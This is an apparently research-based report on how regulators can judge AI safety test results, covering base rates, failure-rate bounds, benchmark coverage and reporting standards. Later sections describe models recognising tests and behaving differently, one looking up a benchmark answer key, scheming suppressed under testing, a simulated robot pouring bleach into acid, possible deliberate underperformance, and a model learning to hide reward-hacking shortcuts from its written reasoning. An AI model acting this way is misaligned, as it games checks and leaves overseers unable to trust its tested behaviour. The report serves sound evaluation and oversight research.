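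Now suppose that the test's sensitivity falls to 30%, perhaps because models have begun to recognise when they are being tested. Seventy dangerous models now pass along with the 855 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 7.6% probability of being dangerous. That is above the threshold, so the regulator should block M whatever the result. If it kept releasing models that pass, the expected cost would be 1,445*B*, compared with 900*B* for blocking everything.

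A larger loss has the same effect. If *L* = 50*B*, the threshold falls to 2.0%. A pass on the better test leaves a probability of 3.4%, which is too high to clear M. The test would need a sensitivity of about 83% for a pass to be enough.

The regulator doesn't need exact figures for *L* and *B*, which nobody has. Among models that pass the better test, 855 are safe for every 30 that are dangerous, or 28.5 to one, so releasing them is right as long as *L* is less than 28.5 times *B*. Among models that the test flags, 45 are safe for every 70 that are dangerous, so blocking them is right as long as *L* is more than about 0.6 times *B*. Following the test's result is therefore right whenever *L* is between about 0.6 and 28.5 times *B*. For the weaker test, with a sensitivity of 30%, that range shrinks to between 1.5 and 12. People who disagree about whether *L* is 5 or 10 times *B* can still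 agree on what to do with either test's result.

They will not agree if some of them fear human extinction. Someone who thinks a wrong release would be 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block would need a test that catches more than 99% of dangerous models before a pass could clear M. Nobody has shown that a test for a catastrophic ability catches that many, so that person would have to base the case for release mostly on other evidence.

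The initial 10% matters as much as the test's quality. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that is right about 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones. A positive result is correct about 16% of the time if only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% of the time if half of them are. A regulator that tests every small chatbot for the ability to attack power stations is also looking for something rare. If only one model in 1,000 had that ability, an alarm from the better test would leave a 1.4% probability of danger, which is below the 4.8% threshold. The alarm would still be a good reason to run a second test.

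### When a result deserves no weight

A test result deserves no weight in a decision it cannot change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that monitor their own AI systems. In its mathematical model, a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding is. This can happen because the company cannot repair anything, or because repairs are so cheap that it makes them all anyway.

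A regulator with no legal power to delay a release can't use test results to decide whether to delay it, but may use them to warn electricity companies. If a safeguard is cheap enough to require for every model, such as a contact point for reporting misuse, the regulator doesn't need a test to decide which models should have it.

A test that is useless for one decision can still be valuable for another. Take the case where *L* = 50*B* and the better test cannot clear M for general release. Suppose that the regulator gets a third option, which is to limit M to vetted users. This costs 0.3*B* if M is safe, because some people lose access, and 5*B* if M is dangerous, because vetting prevents most of the harm but not all of it. (These numbers are invented too.) The expected costs are then:

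| | Release | Vetted users only | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test (10% danger) | 5.0*B* | 0.8*B* | 0.9*B* |
| After a pass (3.4%) | 1.7*B* | 0.5*B* | 1.0*B* |
| After an alarm (61%) | 30.4*B* | 3.2*B* | 0.4*B* |

Without a test, the regulator should choose vetted access. A pass does not change that, but an alarm does, because blocking M then costs much less than letting vetted users have it. The test therefore decides between vetted access and a block, although it made no difference to the choice between release and a block.

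Even the test with 30% sensitivity is useful for deciding which models to examine first. A model that sets off its alarm has a 40% probability of being dangerous, so a regulator with 50 models to examine and enough staff for ten can start with the ones that set it off, but it should not treat the others as cleared.

This means that "regulators should give this test less weight" is an incomplete claim until somebody names the decision.

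### Why an alarm usually proves more than a pass

The odds that M is dangerous are the chance that it is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe. In the invented example, an alarm from the better test multiplies those odds by 14 (70% divided by 5%), while a pass divides them by only about 3 (95% divided by 30%). An alarm is stronger evidence than a pass whenever a test's false-alarm rate is lower than its miss rate, the share of dangerous models that pass.

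Capability tests usually fit that description. A model is unlikely to take over a well-built network by luck, but it can easily fail when a better prompt, tool or budget would have let it succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that to treat a pass as evidence of safety, a tester has to assume that the testers thought of every important way the model could do harm, chose tasks that any dangerous model could do, and brought out the model's full ability. An alarm requires much weaker assumptions. If M can carry out one realistic attack, it doesn't matter that the testers overlooked three others.

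Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by criminals, partly because testers can have better access to a model than criminals will. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, which might find methods that no human had considered. They want regulators to stop development after a sufficiently serious alarm, or when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a pass. A pass without that justification would therefore have no weight as evidence of safety, though Barnett and Thiergart would still want the tests run for what they reveal.

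An alarm is also easier to check than a pass. Testers can read the record of the attack, repeat the attack and ask an outside expert whether it would work on a real network. After a pass, they have no successful attack to examine.

One way to find out how much a pass is worth is to run the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often the test detects it. Kaur calls this a positive control and observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, a regulator has to guess the test's sensitivity, and a wrong guess is worse for a pass than for an alarm. When the sensitivity in the example drops from 70% to 30%, an alarm still multiplies the odds of danger by six, but a pass hardly lowers them.

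Test results need to be weighed differently when regulators want to know how often a model does something, rather than whether it can. Kaur uses a run of 520 prompts to judge whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the run should produce about five harmful answers, so a run with none is strong evidence for the lower rate, and even a run with one favours it. But if the higher rate is below about 1 in 750, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a run with none is for the lower. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 26 times as strong.

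A pass also takes more prompts to be convincing when the failure is rare. Suppose a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds between the two rates. By Kaur's calculation, it needs 915 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if that rate is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Kaur's figures assume that the prompts are independent, but real test sets contain many variations on the same request, so the true requirements are higher. A regulator can therefore take some reassurance from a pass on a test for common problems, such as rude or careless answers, but very little from a pass on a test for rare disasters.

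#### When alarms prove less than they seem to

An alarming test result is sometimes weaker evidence than a reassuring one, and faulty scoring is one reason. Testers often use an AI model to judge whether another model's answers are dangerous, because people cannot read them all. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of how models handle misleading documents, two small AI judges overestimated danger by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7 and agreed with human reviewers little more than chance would predict. The study therefore treats its danger rates as upper limits. Human scoring can also mislead. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI system that conducts job interviews and found that two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The system improved by 0.53 standard deviations over five months, but the raw scores levelled off when the stricter reviewer joined. A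 regulator relying on the raw scores would have missed the improvement, and might have seen a decline in a system whose performance was steady.

Unrealistic tasks are another cause. A pass is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous thing could also do the test task. An alarm is worrying only if a model that can do the test task can also do the dangerous thing. Breaking into a simulated network with planted weaknesses and no defenders does not meet the second condition for attacks on a real electricity company. Red teaming can have a similar problem. Kaur points out that if attackers get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and also from 90% of safe ones, their result is no evidence either way. So before treating a high success rate as an alarm, the regulator needs to know how the same attack does against models it considers acceptable.

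Regulators are also more likely to hear about alarms, because alarms attract attention. Leicht argues that journalists reward frightening findings and have little interest in whether a model misbehaved in 1% of runs or in half of them. Developers can benefit too, since evidence of a dangerous capability also shows that the model is capable. If testers run 20 independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who reads only about that alarm will think worse of the model than the full set of results supports. A regulator can guard against this by asking testers how many tests they ran and what the others showed.

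These are all reasons to examine an alarm before taking a step that is hard to undo. They are weaker reasons to delay a small, temporary step, such as postponing M's release for two weeks while somebody repeats the test.

### How the FDA judges evidence from AI

A regulator that cannot quantify these costs can still ask how much its decision depends on a piece of evidence and how serious a mistake would be. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a framework based on those two questions. It addresses a related problem, since drug companies increasingly send the FDA evidence produced by AI models. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

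Under the framework, a company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly what part the AI model will play in answering it. It then rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is. Together these make up the model risk, and the higher it is, the more the company must do to show that the AI is reliable.

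The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to pick out low-risk patients, who would be sent home. Nothing else would inform that choice, and a patient sent home by mistake could die. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are therefore both high, which makes the model risk high. For Drug B, an AI model checks pictures of vials for whether each contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which makes the AI's influence low and the model risk medium.

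If the company cannot show that the AI is reliable enough, it can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the AI, test the AI more rigorously, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change its modelling approach. The FDA does not have to throw the evidence out, and rejecting that use of the AI is the last of the listed options.

The framework applies to AI evaluations if the test takes the place of the AI model. If the decision to release M to the public depends on a single hacking test, both the test's influence and the consequence of an error are high, so the regulator should demand strong proof that the test works. If the regulator also has findings from an outside red team and M will be released in stages, the test has less influence and can be less reliable. The FDA rates influence and consequence separately, which is useful here because more evidence reduces how much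 depends on the test, but a blackout would be just as bad.

The FDA has not put the framework into effect. The 2025 document is a draft of non-binding recommendations, which Drug Discovery News lists as still unfinished. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The agency does seem to be keeping the general approach. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the idea, the FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do.

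The comparison with frontier AI is weak in three ways. A manufacturer can check the AI's answer by measuring the liquid in a vial, but nobody can check a forecast about a catastrophic attack without waiting for one. The FDA also took the framework's main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based computer models, whose builders have the kind of theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing in deep learning. Finally, a frontier model might behave differently because somebody is assessing it, while the AI model that measures vials does not.

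Reducing a test's influence is also harder than the framework makes it look. It requires other good evidence, and there may be little of it for some of the worst dangers of frontier models. The drug company, by contrast, can always go back to keeping every patient in hospital.

The most important difference is what the law allows by default. If the FDA discounts a company's evidence, the drug stays off the market. But where developers may release an AI model without permission, a regulator that discounts a worrying test result leaves the public exposed to the risk.

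## Check that the test supports the claim drawn from it

Once a regulator has identified the decision it has to make, it can ask what a test result shows. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming about the AI system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right, and some developers have presented high scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that a high score mostly supports a narrower claim, that the model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind in these three sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more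 evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no questions that require a written answer. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show, for example, that models with high GPQA scores also do well in real graduate exams and on logic puzzles.

Even the narrow claim may be less secure than the guide suggests. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the guide that GPQA results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but in the research paper behind it, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), they call this unverified without a comparison to other multiple-choice science tests.

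The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPQA is valid in general. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs. The gap between measurement and claim is widest for abstract qualities such as "reasoning", which nobody can measure directly.

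Suppose model M fails all ten attempts at the attack on the simulated electricity company, and its developer concludes that M "lacks dangerous hacking abilities". The developer tested only one attack on one network. To support the broader claim, the developer would have to show that the test covers the main kinds of attack, that models that do well on it also do well against realistic networks, and that the result holds on networks with a different design. If the developer cannot show this, the regulator can still accept the narrower claim that M failed ten times at this attack with these tools, and ask whether that is enough for the decision.

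### What a claim of safety assumes

Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions a developer makes when it infers "M is safe" from "M failed our tests". For each assumption, a regulator can ask what would justify it and what would show that it is false.

*The testers thought of every threat.* If the worry is misuse, the developer has to show that its experts can find every attack method that criminals could find. This is harder to show if the attackers may work for a government. The assumption has failed if an outsider finds a method missing from the developer's list. A regulator can look for such gaps before release by asking a second team to write its own list without seeing the first.

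*The test tasks stand in for the real harm.* Testers cannot black out a real region, so they use a safer proxy task and assume that a model that fails it would also fail at the real attack. Suppose M fails because the test requires it to write its own malicious software. If criminals can buy that software, M may still be able to help them with the rest of the attack. To justify the assumption, the developer needs experts to show that attackers cannot get around the step M failed. If a model fails the proxy task but succeeds at a more realistic version, the assumption was wrong.

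*The testers brought out the model's full ability.* For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage mostly disappears if the developer publishes the model for download. The assumption is wrong if another team gets a better result from the same model, perhaps just by letting it run longer. For harm a model might cause on its own, testers would need to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have done so. The model might also underperform on purpose.

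*Today's tests show what future models will do.* Testing for simpler abilities can give early warning of a dangerous one only if the dangerous ability cannot appear without them and somebody has time to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think some sequences are predictable, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But two abilities can arise together from a common cause. Forecasters also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, better data and new training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible if developers have to report honestly.

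A good record of past forecasts would help justify this assumption, but Barnett and Thiergart found no such record in 2024. The assumption clearly fails when a new model has a dangerous ability that tests of its predecessor gave no warning of. Results on the easier of AISI's two networks gave some warning in April of what the Astra models would do, but a forecast based only on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been badly wrong.

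Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions and the justification for each, except where publication would help attackers. Independent experts would review them. For high-risk systems, the halt they propose would apply unless the reviewers judged that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify several of the assumptions, so this severe rule would halt many frontier projects today, whatever their test results. A regulator unwilling or unable to go that far can still refuse to draw any conclusion from a pass beyond the specific tests when the developer has not justified its assumptions.

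### Whether the tests cover the danger

A regulator also has to check whether a set of tests covers the danger it is worried about. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of check on 194,955 benchmark questions and found several abilities central to loss of control that none of the questions tested.

Prandi and colleagues chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers mentioned in public documents, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They used an AI model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A question could have more than one label. The AI's labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

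| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making up false information | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Autonomous AI research and development | 0 |

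Large numbers in such a table can be misleading. Most of the questions in the top row come from a general knowledge exam, and they count towards that row because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels by type of risk and calculated that 88% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. But only 642 questions test manipulation itself, and most of the rest are about false information or bias.

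The zeros are harder to dispute, but they apply to only six benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* repeats the finding as though it covered "the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues left out many other public benchmarks and the specialised, often confidential tests that developers commission from outside organisations. Their study therefore does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

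In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under four risks from the EU's code, including loss of control. They rewrote the items, placed them in realistic scenarios, and ran 18 models on them. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of the average. A regulator worried about attackers, who can keep rephrasing a request until it works, should look at the worst responses. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is still uneven across risks.

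A test on the right subject may still leave out numbers that a regulator needs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 102 safety evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools. Most recorded whether an agent overstepped its limits or broke the rules of its task, but only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome. None reported everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up as an agent keeps trying.

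Bouke separates the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given run into the chance that it tries and the chance that its environment lets it succeed. An agent that tries on half of its runs, in an environment that blocks 98% of tries, oversteps on 1% of runs. So does an agent that tries on 2% of its runs in an environment that blocks half of tries. If a customer then uses both agents with no barriers, the rates become 50% and 2%, assuming that the agents behave as before.

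The risk of an agent overstepping also depends on how many attempts it makes. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping and a 1% chance of finishing its task properly, and otherwise tries again. By Bouke's formula, it has about a 9% chance of overstepping within ten attempts and a 43% chance within 100. A regulator who sees only the ten-attempt figure could badly underestimate the risk from an agent that runs for days.

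### How much a clean record proves

Often a developer's evidence is that nothing went wrong in *n* trials. Simple statistics show how much reassurance this can give.

Suppose that M gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the chances of another. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

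(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur gives the number of clean trials that a developer needs for different claims:

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

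The 95% means that a model whose true failure rate was exactly 1% would get through 299 trials without a failure about one time in 20. It does not mean that M has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the regulator believed before the test.

Small tests prove little. If M fails all ten attempts at the attack on the electricity company, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%. Even the upper bound in the bottom row of the table may be too high for a popular product. A chatbot that answers ten million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 will give 100 dangerous answers every day.

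A single failure raises the number of trials a developer needs to support "below 1%" from 299 to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of AI systems that learn by trial and error, recommends starting with a small number of trials and adding more only while the target still looks achievable. This saves money, but the testers should set the stopping rule in advance. If they stop as soon as the results look good, the usual bound will overstate how confident they can be.

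A low success rate per attempt is not enough to rule out some dangers, because an attacker who fails may be able to try again. If a criminal uses M to attack a network and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A claim that M succeeds less than 1% of the time is therefore reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts, such as defenders who notice the early failures.

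### What the calculation leaves out

The upper bound applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. If they never ask M about power stations, its clean answers to other questions put no limit on how often it will help someone attack one. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, and found that the prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. So the prompts do not represent ordinary use, but they may still represent what attackers ask. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

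The calculation also assumes independent trials, but if M refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse variations on it. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of variations and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the groups directly.

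The testers also have to say what they count as a trial. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to its Claude 2 model had produced a response more harmful than a preset refusal. But the company had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were harmful. The rate per response is what matters to users, and Kaur points out that nobody can work it out from the report. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial. Testers who run 300 attacks on the same simulated network learn a lot about that network but may learn little about others.

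Scoring errors also matter, because the bound covers only the failures that the scorer notices. If an AI judge catches half of M's dangerous answers, the developer needs 598 apparently clean trials to support "below 1%", about twice as many as with a perfect judge. A regulator needs to know how often the judge is wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* surveys 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and reports that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between scorers. The papers are not a random sample, so the share in the whole field may differ. The survey also cites a benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Such an agent could also pass a safety test that checks only whether it caused harm.

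### What a report must disclose

A regulator can make these checks only if the test report contains enough detail. ISED, Canada's industry ministry, sets out a minimum in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of an international network of government AI testing bodies. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. To show why uncertainty matters, it describes a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% range for the model's score on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

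For the checks in this section, a regulator needs some further details that Kaur, Barnett and Thiergart ask for:

| What the report should disclose | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and why the test supports it | Whether the claim goes beyond the test |
| The threats considered, and those left out | Whether the tests cover the danger |
| The model version, tools, running time and safeguards | Whether the testers brought out its full ability |
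| The number of trials and failures, and what counts as a trial | The upper bound on the failure rate |
| How many prompts are variations on one another | Whether the trials are independent |
| How the testers scored answers, and how often people agreed | How many failures the scoring may have missed |
| The result for a model known to have the dangerous ability | Whether the test can detect the danger |
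| Who paid for the test and who chose what to publish | Whether someone should repeat it independently |

Most published results fall well short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. These figures cover all kinds of benchmark, so they may not be typical of safety tests. But in a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

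Current checklists are most developed for simple tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and these are expected to be updated as the science improves. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also covers automated tests, but leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. A regulator assessing M's attack on the electricity company would need guidance on all three.

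Developers have good reasons to keep some details from the public. A full account of a successful attack could help criminals, and published test questions could end up in training data. ISED recommends giving sensitive material to trusted bodies such as governments and a general description to the public. The risks of publication are therefore a poor reason to withhold details from a regulator that can keep them secure. If a developer withholds them anyway, the regulator cannot check a passing result and should not relax any restriction because of it. If a test suggests a danger but the same details are missing, the regulator still has reason to demand the full record, and perhaps to delay the release until it arrives.

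## Allow for influence by the developer or the model

A test report can disclose everything a regulator needs and still mislead if the developer prepared model M for the test, or if M behaves differently when it recognises a test. The usual statistics allow for neither possibility because they treat each trial as a fair sample of M's behaviour. If M behaved better than usual throughout the test, 299 clean trials are little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

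### The measurement trap

When a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the number, and it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Schools under pressure over exam results teach to the exam, and programmers whose bosses count lines of code write long, repetitive code. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 in connection with monetary policy, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies the idea to AI tests.

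AI developers can distort test results by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had got into the model's training data, and the Llama 2 report identified similar contamination. As more benchmarks leaked, a higher score could mean that a model had become more capable or just that it had seen the questions.

Contamination can mislead a regulator in either direction, depending on the test. If M's training data includes a description of the simulated electricity network and how to attack it, M may complete the attack from memory and look more dangerous than it is. If the leaked test checks whether M refuses dangerous requests, M may have learned to refuse those particular requests and so look safer than it is. A developer that wants to release M has more reason to look for contamination that makes M seem dangerous than for contamination that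 makes it seem safe.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately by writing software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015. The cars did produce the low emissions that the testers recorded, so measuring more carefully under the same conditions would not have exposed the fraud.

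An AI developer could deliberately design a model to behave better in tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars, but Gasser and colleagues think the risk is broader, because a model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, it could behave well only in tests and score as well as a model that always behaves well.

They also write that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation, because benchmarks feed directly into what training rewards. That is too strong for some tests, since a developer that has never seen the tasks in a government hacking test cannot train M on them. But M may still have learned what tests look like in general, and a developer that knows the results can release whichever version of M did best. Gasser and colleagues conclude that better tests can reduce the problem but never eliminate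 it, so regulators have to keep checking whether a test still measures the danger.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test as a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published evidence for it. Anthropic reported one case in March 2026. While answering questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

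Models don't always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers also examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognized a test in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding. The figure was under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to take part. In one test of Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote down a suspicion in roughly 9% of transcripts. These figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that testers who count only what a model writes will miss many cases.

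A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly acting against what people want. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the reduction therefore came from the models recognising the test.

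A model's behavior may also depend on what it thinks a test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected about 27,000 answers from the model Qwen3-32B to 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model suspicious. It refused 35% of the time when it wrote nothing about a test, 43% when it thought someone was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought someone was testing its safety. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" can therefore hide large differences. The rates do not show that suspicion caused the refusals, since the model might have refused the requests that look most like safety tests anyway.

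The evidence from a study of robots is less clear. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models 11 tasks that combine an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, a colleague asks the robot to mix the contents of two stock bottles that contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task had six forms, from a question in a chat to control of a simulated robot arm. The models acted unsafely in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 80%.

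DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Alt warns that if this pattern is general, simulations will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use. But Alt finds that awareness "does not appear to systematically influence outcomes". In one episode with the bleach and acid, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably meant to pour, and did so.

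Part of the gap between 24% and 39% may not be due to awareness. Where Alt could see the models' reasoning, it showed suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes that asked for a single answer, but in only 6% of those in which the models controlled the robot step by step. The single-answer episodes were also safer overall, so the difference between suspicious episodes and the rest partly reflects the type of task.

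The evidence does not support reducing the weight of test results by a fixed amount whenever a model recognizes that it is being tested. Recognizing the test raised a model's score on BrowseComp, made models look better behaved in the scheming tests, and had an uncertain effect on the robots.

### Which claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues work out what a regulator can still conclude when a model may behave differently in tests. Their "evaluation differential" is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions minus how often it occurs in conditions like ordinary use.

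In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the limit for ordinary use is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points. The rate in ordinary use is then 5 − (−20) = 25%, which is above the limit.

Repeating the same test will not reveal the gap between how a model behaves in tests and in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. The first always shows some behaviour in tests and never in use, while the second shows it half the time in both. If testers average over an equal mix of the two conditions, each model scores 50%, although the gap is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Testers have to measure the two conditions separately to tell the models apart.

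The damage to a safety claim depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Claim | What remains of it if tests and use may differ |
|---|---|
| M can complete this attack | It stands, because M did so under the conditions of the test |
| M misbehaves in 5% of cases | The true rate in use may be higher or lower |
| M misbehaves in fewer than 10% of cases in use | It may be false, even with a test result of 5%, if tests suppress the behaviour |
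| Any claim about use, when nobody can estimate the differential | It is undetermined, and the regulator should treat it as weakened |

The first row is another reason to take alarms from capability tests seriously, but the claim that still holds after allowing for influence can be narrow. Claude Opus 4.6 answered BrowseComp questions, but it found some of the answers in the answer key, so its score is poor evidence of how well it does ordinary research. A regulator should likewise check whether M worked out the attack on the electricity company or looked it up.

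To estimate the differential, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that repeats the test tasks on the same version of the model in conditions resembling real use. Independent raters check whether they can tell these conditions from the test conditions, but the model may still detect differences that people miss. Some tasks exist only as tests, so no convincing imitation of real use is possible for them. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied the method only to published reports, none of which included the matched comparison it needs.

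### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of test awareness or cheating. But training can teach a model to stop mentioning what it is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

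*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Anyone who judged the first model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

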